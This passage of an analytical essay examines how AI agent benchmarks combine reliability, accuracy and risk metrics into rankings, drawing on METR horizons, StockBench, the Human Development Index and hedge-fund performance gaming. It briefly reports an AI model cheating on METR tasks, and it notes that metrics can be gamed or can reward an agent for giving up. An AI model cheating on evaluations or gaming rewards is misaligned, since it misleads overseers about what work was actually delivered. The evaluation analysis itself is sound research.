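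Real agents show a milder form of the same effect. The least accurate agent in Princeton's results solves 16.7% of tasks, yet has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. An agent that solves about half the tasks has the lowest, at 0.55. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

The least accurate agent still comes last in overall reliability, mainly because it is badly overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.43. If it simply reported 16.7% confidence on every task, its Brier score would rise to 0.86, higher than that of any agent in the table. Its reliability would rise from 0.69 to 0.83, moving it from last place to seventh without solving any more tasks.

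This also affects the paper's main finding, that consistency lags behind accuracy. A model can become less consistent as it improves from solving almost nothing to solving half its tasks some of the time, so the metric itself causes some of the lag. It can't account for all of it, because recent models solve well over half their tasks and should become more consistent as they improve further.

A composite score meant to rank agents therefore needs to include accuracy or require a minimum level of it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy, and they warn that developers could game the metrics without fixing the underlying failures. Used alone as a training reward, the reliability score would favour giving up, much as the mean minus 1.5 standard deviations favoured the idle policy. pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.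 Training a model to agree with itself carries a similar risk.

### Why the authors could be wrong

In *New Paper*, a post about the February version, team members Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running any experiments.

They also consider whether reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since users might tolerate unpredictable failures in 1% of cases. They think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% for agents working alone in high-stakes settings, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that.

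Their third doubt is that reliability may still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending the trend in a straight line would give 100% reliability in three years, but they don't expect the line to stay straight, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Results from future models will settle this doubt, while the other two concern what to measure and what users need.

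The paper adds that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

### How consistency changes with task length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time, an agent completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) examined this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times in each of two software set-ups, for 23,392 episodes in total.

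Two of the four proposed metrics are the reliability decay curve, which shows how pass^k changes from one task-length group to the next, and the graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit by adding up the weights of completed subtasks. In software engineering, the graceful degradation score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how well an agent does. The score measures how much of the work gets done on average, not whether repeated attempts agree.

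The variance amplification factor compares how much success rates vary from task to task among long and short tasks:

VAF = variance of success rates on long tasks / variance on short tasks

Khanal and colleagues expected a high value to indicate instability, but the stronger models scored at least 2.37, while the middle group scored at most 1.26. To see how this can happen, suppose every task either always succeeds or always fails, so that the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the share of tasks solved. A strong model that solves 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones has 5.3 times as much variance on long tasks as on short ones. For a weak model that solves 50% and 20%, the factor is 0.64. The weak model looks steadier because it fails most of the long tasks, a flaw this measure shares with outcome consistency.

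The fourth metric, the meltdown onset point, is meant to find the moment when an agent stops working coherently. It is based on the entropy of the agent's last few tool calls, a measure of how mixed they are, and a sudden rise to a high level counts as a meltdown. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious strategies. The metric may also contribute, because an agent that uses many different tools has high entropy even if its plan is sound. An agent that repeats the same call forever has zero entropy, although Khanal and colleagues count such loops as meltdowns too.

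Giving agents a memory of earlier steps on long tasks either made no difference or hurt performance for each of the ten models tested.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports the task lengths at which agents reach given success rates. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance.

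Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the values below from METR's data file on October 6, 2026. METR had last updated its page on May 8. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

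At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 can do tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 can, but at 80% the two are almost level. A stricter requirement could reverse the order of two models. METR models success rate as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so a model's 50% and 80% horizons determine the rest of its curve. On these curves, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cross at a success rate of about 91%. At 99%, the older model would have a horizon of about 46 seconds and the newer one about 19 seconds. These figures go far beyond what the data can support, and the confidence intervals are wide even at 80%. But they show that a longer 50% horizon does not guarantee a longer one at the success rate a user needs.

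The 80% horizon also depends more on the choice of tasks. On METR's original set, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. On the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the 50% horizon was almost unchanged and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, though the difference is still within the margin of error.

A horizon doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts at the same task. An agent with an 80% success rate at a given task length could succeed at every task four times in five, or it could always succeed at 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row on a randomly chosen task is 51% in the first case and 80% in the second. Khanal and colleagues make a similar objection to the 50% horizon.

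Cheating can affect the result more than the required success rate does. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate is lower if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and higher if they count as successes. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable. The lowest figure is the most useful for deciding how much work to give the model, because a run that cheats doesn't deliver the work the task asked for.

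## How do the combining rule and the weights decide the ranking?

Adding accuracy to a reliability score doesn't always stop a consistently useless agent from scoring well. The combining rule determines how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. The agent from the previous section solves one of 26 airline tasks and gives up on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.04 and its reliability is a perfect 1. Averaging the two gives 0.52, multiplying them and taking the square root gives 0.20, and taking the lower of the two gives 0.04.

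### Five combining rules

Suppose two agents receive scores between 0 and 1 for gain and for stability. One scores 0.9 for gain and 0.1 for stability, and the other scores 0.5 for both.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Can strength pay for weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, at a constant rate |
| Geometric mean | 0.3 | 0.5 | Partly, and less as the weak component falls |
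| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Threshold of 0.2 on each, then the mean | Rejected | 0.5 | Only above the threshold |
| Strict priority, gain first | Wins | Loses | Stability only breaks ties |

The arithmetic mean is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a one-point increase in gain always offsets a one-point loss of stability, however little stability is left. Unequal weights change how much gain is needed to offset that loss, but the amount is still the same for every agent.

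Under the geometric mean, how much gain an agent needs to offset a drop in stability depends on its current gain and stability. If the first agent's stability falls from 0.10 to 0.09, its gain has to rise from 0.9 to 1.0 to keep the score at 0.3. If the balanced agent's stability falls from 0.50 to 0.49, its gain has to rise by only about 0.01 to keep its score the same.

The minimum ignores everything except the weakest component, so an agent with (0.5, 1.0) scores no better than one with (0.5, 0.5). All three rules are cases of the power mean:

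Mₚ = [ (xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2 ]^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Designers can therefore choose any degree of compensation between the arithmetic mean and the minimum. With p = −1, for example, the first agent scores 0.18.

A threshold allows free compensation above the line and none below it. An agent with 0.19 for stability is out and one with 0.21 is in, although chance could easily account for the difference. (Gating, covered later, uses a similar rule in training.)

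Strict priority is even more sensitive to chance. Measured gains are almost never exactly equal, so stability almost never affects the ranking. If total gain comes first, the spiky agent from the ten-episode example beats the steady one by 20 to 18, regardless of drawdown. Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose gains less than 2 points apart count as equal, and three agents have gains of 20, 18.5 and 17 with drawdowns of 6, 3 and 1. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on drawdown, but the first beats the third on gain.

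### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries, switched from one of these rules to another in 2010. Its components are health, education and income. Each becomes a score between 0 and 1 by means of fixed bounds:

component score = (value − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores until 2010, when UNDP switched to the geometric mean to end perfect substitutability, where a gain in one component fully offsets a loss in another.

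For most countries, the geometric and arithmetic means give similar results. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would be 0.525. The education score is itself an arithmetic mean of 0.578 for the schooling children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling adults have had. UNDP lets one fully offset the other because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. Using a geometric mean there too would lower Benin's index to 0.495.

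The combining rule matters far more when one score is close to zero. In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe's income per person was $176, just above the lower bound of $163, so its income score was about 0.01. Its index was 0.14, the lowest of any country. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) cites a calculation by the economist Martin Ravallion that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 0.24. The index is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so Zimbabwe's health score would have had to rise about fivefold.

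Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, also calculated how much extra yearly income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index. It took $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he added that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

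Rodríguez (2010), head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, had already defended the new formula against earlier critics who drew on Ravallion's work. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, he argued that the index measures people's capabilities, not what a life is worth. In his view, the large differences in exchange rates mean only that extra income does little for capabilities in rich countries. He also calculated that the new formula lowered sub-Saharan Africa's index only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) replied that the switch alone considerably lowered the scores of countries that were already near the bottom, many of them in that region. Both claims can be true, since a regional average can hide a large effect on a country like Zimbabwe. But even if the index measures only capabilities, the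 exchange rates still determine whether a policy that trades health for income raises it.

Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, partly because he thinks an extra year of life should count equally in every country. That moral argument has no obvious equivalent for AI agents, but two of his technical objections apply to any geometric mean. One is that a single zero makes the whole index zero, whatever the other scores are. A country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 has an index of zero, and it still does if the first score rises to 0.8. The arithmetic mean would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

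His other objection is that the result depends heavily on the lower bound. If the bound for income had been $100 instead of $163, Zimbabwe's income score would have been 0.08 and its index would have nearly doubled, to about 0.27. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change would have added only about 0.02. In general, moving a component's zero point can change the ranking under a geometric mean but not under a weighted sum, where it adds the same amount to every total. Changing a component's unit can change the ranking only under a weighted sum.

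Sensible exchange rates don't guarantee a sensible ranking. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* compares the Human Development Index with Ravallion's proposed alternative and finds that the alternative has more sensible exchange rates, but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. Anyone designing a composite score for agents should therefore check both.

### Balanced options that no weighted sum selects

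Weighted sums also have a limitation that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose there are three agents, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the first component has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are:

w, 1 − w and 0.4

Suppose two agents score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on components weighted w and 1 − w, and a third scores between 0 and 0.5 on both. The first two have weighted sums of w and 1 − w, one of which is always at least 0.5, so the third agent never wins, although neither of the others beats it on both components. The geometric mean and the minimum both rank it first because the other two score zero. A weighted sum can select a balanced agent only if that agent does at least as well as a point on the straight line between the two extremes. An agent at (0.6, 0.6), for instance, wins for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

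A designer who wants balance may therefore adjust the weights and see the choice switch from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5, without ever getting the agent in the middle.

Sometimes rejecting that agent is reasonable. Choosing at random between the first two agents in each episode gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both components. This works if the components are averages, such as mean gain, but not for worst-case loss, because a long record of switching between the two agents will eventually include the worst results of both.

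### Weights and units

Within a weighted sum, a small change in the weights can be enough to change the winner. Suppose the score in the ten-episode example is total gain minus w times maximum drawdown:

steady agent: 18 − w

spiky agent: 20 − 6w

The scores are equal at w = 0.4, and the steady agent wins only when w is higher. If the spiky agent's best episode had yielded 40 instead of 30, its drawdown would still be 6, but the steady agent would win only if w were above 2.4. A large enough spike can therefore offset any drawdown.

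The effect of a weight also depends on the units. Using mean gain instead of total gain makes the gains ten times smaller but leaves the drawdowns unchanged. The steady agent then wins for any w above 0.04, even though the agents and the designer's priorities are the same.

A designer can report the range of weights over which the winner stays the same, rather than defend one set. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, devotes a chapter to this kind of testing. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, with the same countries ranked under several sets of weights and several combining rules. The OECD also cautions that users often misinterpret composite indexes because it is unclear how they were built.

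### Nominal and effective weight

A component's nominal weight is its coefficient. Its effective weight is its actual influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much the agents differ on that component. One score in the first section added the total gain and the worst episode and subtracted the drawdown and the standard deviation, all with a coefficient of 1. The steady agent won by 13 points, and 8 of those came from the standard deviation because the two agents differed most on it.

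With many agents, one way to measure effective weight is by each component's share of the variation in the composite score S:

share of component i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, S) / var(S)

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The shares add up to 1. If all agents get the same score on a component, its share is zero whatever its nominal weight.

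Princeton's reliability results show how large the difference can be. An equal-weight average of accuracy and reliability would mostly reproduce the accuracy ranking, since accuracy varies over a range 3.5 times as wide. (Differences in spread also matter when several rewards train a language model, as a later section explains.)

Converting every component to the same spread removes this problem, but correlated components still count the same property more than once. The Sharpe, Sortino and Calmar ratios all divide an average gain by some measure of risk, so an agent that does well on one usually does well on the others. Suppose a score gives equal weight to these three and to a fourth, unrelated component. If all four have the same spread and each pair of ratios has a correlation of 0.9, the three ratios account for 89% of the variation in the score. The fourth component accounts for only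 11%, although its nominal weight is 25%.

Counting how many components an agent wins has the same weakness. In *INVESTORBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of trading agents, the language model Palmyra-Fin-70B traded shares with the ticker UVV and earned 37.9%, compared with 36.6% for buying and holding them. Buying and holding did better on the other three measures:

| | Return | Sharpe ratio | Volatility | Maximum drawdown |
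|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-70B | 37.9% | 2.04 | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| Buy and hold | 36.6% | 2.11 | 29.3% | 15.4% |

The count is three to one, but two of the three wins reflect much the same thing, because volatility, the standard deviation of returns, is also the denominator of the Sharpe ratio. If the score were return minus w times drawdown, Palmyra-Fin-70B would stay ahead until w reached about 2.3.

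### Weights in a trading benchmark

The StockBench ranking by Chen and colleagues, which gives equal weight to return, drawdown and the Sortino ratio, has a similar overlap. Return and the Sortino ratio have a correlation of 0.90 across the 13 models and the passive portfolio. A recalculation from the rounded published figures attributes 35% of the variation in the composite score to return, 37% to the Sortino ratio and 28% to drawdown. These shares are close to the nominal weights, but return and the Sortino ratio largely measure the same thing, so profit counts for more than twice as much as drawdown in the score.

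Kimi-K2 ranks first until drawdown counts about 1.3 times as much as each of the other components. Return and the Sortino ratio are so similar that it would be reasonable to give drawdown as much weight as the two combined, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct would then rank first.

The published ranking also doesn't follow from the published formula. Chen and colleagues define drawdown as a negative number and subtract its z-score. Taken literally, the formula rewards deep drawdowns and would rank Qwen3-235B-Think, the model with the highest return, first and Kimi-K2 fifth. The published order clearly counts drawdowns against a model, but equal weights don't reproduce it even with the sign corrected. Giving drawdown 0.4 times the weight of each other component reproduces all 14 published places. This doesn't prove that the ranking used that weight, but it shows how easily readers who see only the ranks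 can mistake one set of weights for another.

The combining rule also changes Qwen3-235B-Think's rank. When each component is rescaled so that the worst entry in the field scores 0 and the best scores 1, the arithmetic mean puts it sixth and the geometric mean puts it eleventh. Its drawdown of 14.9% is close to the worst in the field, the passive portfolio's 15.2%, so it scores only 0.08 on that component. Under the geometric mean, its high return makes up for little of this. But if the drawdown scale ended at 20% instead of 15.2%, the geometric mean would also put it sixth. As in Anand's objection about lower bounds, the penalty depends on where the scale ends.

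### How a new competitor can change the order

Normalisation means putting components on a common scale. StockBench does this with z-scores, which are based on the average and spread of the ranked agents' results, so the scale depends on which agents are included.

Min-max scaling takes it from the lowest and highest results instead:

min-max score = (x − lowest in the field) / (highest in the field − lowest in the field)

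With either method, adding an agent changes everyone else's scores, and it can reverse the order of two agents whose own results haven't changed.

For example, if another model entered StockBench with a 10% loss, a 14% drawdown and a Sortino ratio of −0.05, it would come last but would move Qwen3-235B-Instruct ahead of Kimi-K2 into first place. The table shows Kimi-K2's lead over Qwen3-235B-Instruct on each component in z-scores, where positive numbers favour Kimi-K2.

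| | Return | Drawdown | Sortino ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | −0.34 | −0.57 | +1.08 | +0.17 |
| With the additional model | −0.16 | −0.59 | +0.58 | −0.17 |

The newcomer's return and Sortino ratio are so low that they greatly increase the spread of both components. The gaps between existing models on these components therefore shrink when measured in standard deviations, and Kimi-K2's large lead on the Sortino ratio falls by almost half. The newcomer's drawdown is ordinary, so Qwen3-235B-Instruct keeps its advantage on that component. Removing the weakest existing model, GPT-OSS-20B, has the opposite effect and increases Kimi-K2's lead in the composite score from 0.06 to 0.14.

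Min-max scaling gives the same reversal, and Kimi-K2's original lead is even smaller, at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer whose model is in second place could therefore take first place by also entering a bad model. There is no sign that anyone has done this on StockBench, but a leaderboard that accepts many variants from one company should not use a scale that those variants can shift.

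If the bounds are fixed, adding an entry doesn't change the other scores. The Human Development Index, for example, currently measures life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Comparing every agent with the same reference has the same effect. When *INVESTORBENCH* compares types of model, it reports their average results relative to buying and holding.

The choice of bounds affects the effective weights. With a weighted sum, doubling the distance between a component's bounds halves its influence. An upper bound can also remove a component's influence at the top of the ranking. UNDP stops counting income above $75,000 per person, so differences in income among the nine countries that exceeded that level in 2023 don't affect their order.

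### When the winner depends on the metric

Ranking by a single metric is the same as giving one component all the weight. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, describes a comparison in which two metrics ranked different methods first. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Such models can become unstable during reinforcement learning, and Verma tested several remedies. GSPO changes how the training algorithm calculates its updates, JITTER stops the model from relying on too few experts, and COMBO uses both.

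GSPO reached the highest reward during training, 0.617, and COMBO came fourth. The standard algorithm without a remedy came last, with −0.951. When Verma compared the methods after the same number of training steps, COMBO was ahead on validation problems that the model had not trained on. Verma attributes the difference to the metrics, since one measures how far a method gets in training and the other measures how fast it improves on new problems.

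That is plausible, but missing data accounts for part of the disagreement. The program that extracted the training rewards read a log that ended near step 49, although COMBO's run continued to step 81. The book is also inconsistent about later validation scores. One chapter gives scores that rise from 0.508 at step 40 to 0.653 at step 70, but according to another, COMBO has none after step 40. The two chapters agree only on the comparison at step 40, so this case is weaker evidence than the StockBench recalculations that the choice of metric alone can change the winner.

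Verma's account also shows the risk of a strict threshold. Verma first stopped COMBO's run at around step 50 because its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, had fallen too low. After the run resumed, validation accuracy rose from 0.586 at step 50 to 0.645 at step 60, according to the chapter with the later scores. Because of the threshold, Verma had nearly eliminated the method that did best on the validation problems. Verma now recommends basing such decisions on validation accuracy once a remedy has proved stable.

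Verma also advises choosing the metric and the training budget before a comparison starts, and reporting every metric for every method. Otherwise researchers can wait for the results and then pick the metric that favours their preferred method. The same advice applies to weights, bounds and combining rules, because changing any of them can also change the winner.

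## How can a steady record be produced without skill?

No choice of weights helps if every component looks good for the same wrong reason. Take a bet that wins 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 99 otherwise. Its expected gain is zero:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

An agent that makes this bet 50 times wins every time with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. If it does, its record shows a gain of 1 in every episode, with no drawdown and a standard deviation of zero, so its Sharpe ratio is infinite. The bet's true standard deviation is 9.95 and its true Sharpe ratio is zero.

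The 3/n bound gives some warning, since 50 clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, and this bet loses money on average at any rate above 1%. But the bet's designer can make the loss rarer and larger. A bet that wins 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 999 otherwise also has an expected gain of zero, and the chance of seeing no loss in 50 episodes is 95%.

### Selling insurance against a crash

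Traders buy and sell such bets as options. A put option pays its owner if a price ends up below a set level, the strike price, and a call option pays if the price ends up above it. The seller receives a fee, called the premium, at the start. A put with a strike price far below today's price works like insurance against a crash. It usually pays nothing, so a trader who keeps selling such puts collects steady premiums until there is a crash.

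Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which combination of options gives the highest Sharpe ratio to a manager who cannot predict prices. They began with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of each US industry's shares will do better that year. Every year from 1981 to 1999, the analyst buys that half and bets against the other. With money spread equally across industries, the strategy gains between 46% and 101% every year, and 64% on average, but its Sharpe ratio is only 4.26. For utilities alone the ratio is 2.54, which is within the range of 1 to 3 that ordinary strategies often reach when tested on past data.

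The ratio is so low because it penalises swings above the average as well as below it. If the analyst threw away any gain above 60% in each year, the average return would fall to 57% but the ratio would rise to about 11.7. If the analyst threw away any gain above 46%, the worst year's return, the ratio would be infinite.

A manager without foresight can't throw away high returns after the fact, but can sell them in advance. Selling a call gives the buyer all gains above the strike price in exchange for a premium now. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the best payoff for every possible outcome i:

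xᵢ = x̄ + (x̄ / S²) × (1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where S² = Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ − 1

Here x̄ is the average gain the manager aims for, S is the highest Sharpe ratio available, and pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i. The probability implied by market prices, qᵢ, is the price of a contract that pays $1 in that outcome, adjusted for interest. The two probabilities differ because investors will pay more for crash insurance than it returns on average, so qᵢ/pᵢ is above 1 for crashes and below 1 for booms.

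Under the formula, the losses fall in the outcomes where the market pays most for accepting them. Since qᵢ/pᵢ can't fall below zero, the gain can't exceed x̄ + x̄/S². In Goetzmann and colleagues' standard model of share prices, qᵢ/pᵢ has no upper limit in a crash, so the losses have no limit either.

The opening bet is a simple case. It amounts to selling insurance that pays out 100 with probability 0.01, at a fair price of 1. If buyers are willing to pay 2, the seller gains 2 or loses 98, with an average gain of 1. Then S² is 0.0101, and the formula gives exactly those two payoffs:

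disaster: 1 + 99 × (1 − 0.02/0.01) = −98

no disaster: 1 + 99 × (1 − 0.98/0.99) = 2

The seller's true Sharpe ratio is 0.10 per episode, but until the disaster happens the measured ratio is infinite.

The improvement in the true ratio is usually modest. Goetzmann and colleagues considered a share index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, assuming an interest rate of 5%. Holding the index gives a yearly ratio of 0.631. The best strategy raises it to 0.748, and selling calls at a single strike price raises it to 0.731. Over one month, the best strategy improves the ratio by only 1.4%. Most of the danger therefore comes from records too short to include the crash, and Goetzmann and colleagues point out that even several years can be a small sample for such strategies.

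The best way to raise the score also depends on the reporting period. A fund with a true monthly ratio of 0.6 should sell only monthly returns more than 1.54 standard deviations above its average, which costs it 5% of its return. If its clients look at yearly returns instead, it should sell everything above a point 1.14 standard deviations *below* the average, which costs it more than 60% of its average return.

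Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. According to a 2002 Wall Street Journal report, it promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. That is the payoff from selling crash insurance, and part of the fund's success apparently came from selling puts on US share indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. The case rests on a newspaper account and doesn't establish how much of the loss came from the options.

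Switching to alpha, another common measure, doesn't solve the problem. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its market exposure doesn't explain, and many investors treat it as a sign of skill. *Performance Maximization* (2011) derives the strategy that raises alpha most for a given risk, which is again to hold the benchmark and sell options on it.

### More risk after a bad start

A manager can also adjust the amount of risk during the measurement period. Leverage, which means borrowing to enlarge a position, multiplies the average gain and the standard deviation alike, so by itself it leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. It does matter once part of the record exists, because the final ratio combines old and new results. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the average gain that the manager should aim for in the remaining time:

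future target = past average × (1 + 1/S_past²) / (1 + 1/S²)

S_past is the ratio so far, and the formula applies only if the past average is positive. In their example, 40% of the period has passed, the past standard deviation is 15%, and the best available ratio is 0.6. The formula gives these targets:

| Average gain so far | Best target for the rest |
|---|---|
| −2% | As high as possible |
| 2% | 30% |
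| 6% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 14% | 8.0% |

After a good start, the manager should be cautious, because a large gain would increase the spread more than it helps the average. After a loss, the manager should borrow heavily, so that the early results become small compared with what follows. With enough leverage, the expected ratio for the whole period is about 0.43 in this example, however large the early loss was, but the actual outcome could be ruinous.

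Whether managers behave this way is less certain. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and a 1999 study that disputed it using daily data. They say the evidence on hedge funds is also mixed. Managers may also have other reasons to gamble after a loss, such as fear of losing their jobs.

### Copying a skilled manager's record

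Options can do more than raise a ratio. With them, an unskilled manager can reproduce a particular record, and Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how often this works. They express each year's result as a factor x relative to a benchmark such as government bonds, so beating the benchmark by 10% gives x = 1.10. A manager has no skill if the expected factor is never above 1, whatever has happened before. Their theorem is that such a manager can produce any sequence of factors of 1 or more with a probability of at least:

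1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

For ten years at 10% above the benchmark, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 0.386.

The proof constructs the trade. Suppose the manager has $100 million and wants a factor of 1.10 this year. (Interest makes no difference to the argument.)

1. The manager sells options that each pay $1 if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain date. The level is such that each option sells for 1 − 1/1.10, or 9.09 cents.
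2. Selling 110 million of them brings in $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the market stays above the level, the manager keeps the $110 million. If it doesn't, the buyers get everything and the fund is worth nothing.
4. Since people expect shares to earn more than interest, a put costs at least as much as it pays on average. The chance of having to pay is therefore at most 9.09%, and the fund survives with a probability of at least 1/1.10.
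5. Repeating the trade every year multiplies these probabilities, which gives the theorem.

The opening bet is the same trade on a smaller scale. It turns a fund of 99 into 100 with probability 0.99 and into zero otherwise, so its factor is 100/99.

The mimic doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earns the returns, only what they are. The trade can be over within a day, and the fund can hold ordinary assets for the rest of the reporting period. Foster and Young concede that an auditor might see through the trade in this simple form, but they say managers can easily disguise it.

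The manager doesn't have to be dishonest either. Someone who sincerely believes in a strategy that earns small gains and hides a large risk produces the same record as a fraud, and Foster and Young argue that the difference hardly matters to investors. (Whether AI agents trained on such ratios also learn to hide risk is the subject of the next section.)

### Delayed pay, penalties and disclosure

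The theorem would matter less if investors could write a contract that only skilled managers would accept. Hedge funds typically charge a yearly fee of 1% to 2% of the money they manage, plus 20% of the profit above a benchmark. Foster and Young examined several proposals for making such contracts harder to exploit.

With a high-water mark, the manager gets a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This doesn't affect the mimic, whose fund rises every year until it collapses.

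If the bonus is postponed for ten years, a collapse at any time wipes it out, but the fake returns compound and make the final bonus larger, which offsets that risk. Suppose a $100 million fund charges 2% a year and appears to beat a 5% bond yield by 10% a year. If it survives, the postponed bonus is $43.3 million. Foster and Young's working paper gives this as the expected bonus, but the figure leaves out the 61% chance of a collapse. With that included, a manager who adds nothing can expect a bonus of about $16.7 million, plus about $24 million in total from the yearly fees.

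A clawback, which makes managers repay earlier bonuses after a loss, has much the same effect as postponing the bonuses if it recovers the full amount. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the version of the work published in 2010, concludes that neither measure removes the opportunity to cheat unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't help either. The mimic's stake grows or disappears along with the fund, but its expected value is no lower than if the mimic had bought bonds. Managers may also be able to offset the risk to their stake with trades elsewhere.

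Penalties come closest to working. Suppose the manager has to deposit an amount D, which investors keep if the fund collapses. Let X be the product of all the yearly factors and F the total fee. A skilled manager could have invested D privately and earned D(X − 1), so the job is worth taking only if:

F > D(X − 1)

The mimic earns F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so the job is worth taking only if:

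F/X > D(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying both sides by X gives the same condition. With ten years at 10% and a deposit of $10 million, both managers accept a fee above $15.9 million and refuse one below it. Any deposit large enough to deter the mimic therefore also deters the skilled manager.

This argument assumes that the mimic cares only about the average outcome, but many people would not risk their careers on a 61% chance of collapse. Foster and Young reply that a manager can start several seemingly unrelated funds and place independent bets in each, which makes the total income fairly predictable. That is possible in principle but harder to conceal than a single fund. The theorem also shows only that mimicry is possible, not how common it is.

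Disclosure helps because it provides information that the returns don't contain. An investor who knows that a fund has sold 110 million of these options can work out that the fund will be worth nothing if the market falls far enough. A month-end list of holdings may not be enough, since a mimic can open and close the trade within a day. Investors would need to see the trades or understand the strategy, which a skilled manager may be reluctant to reveal. Foster and Young think skilled managers will have to accept such disclosure, because investors who can't tell them from mimics may eventually leave both.

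### Smoothing

A fund can also look steady by reporting its real gains and losses gradually. If an asset rarely trades, its latest price may be months old, and part of this month's change in value will only show up later. This delay can be innocent, but a manager with some freedom in valuing assets can also hold back part of a good month's gain to offset a bad month's loss. *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* (Getmansky, Lo and Makarov, 2004) models the link between rarely traded assets and returns that resemble the preceding ones.

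The effect on the Sharpe ratio is easy to calculate. Suppose the true monthly returns are independent, and the fund reports the average of the latest k months. The mean stays the same, but the standard deviation falls by a factor of √k:

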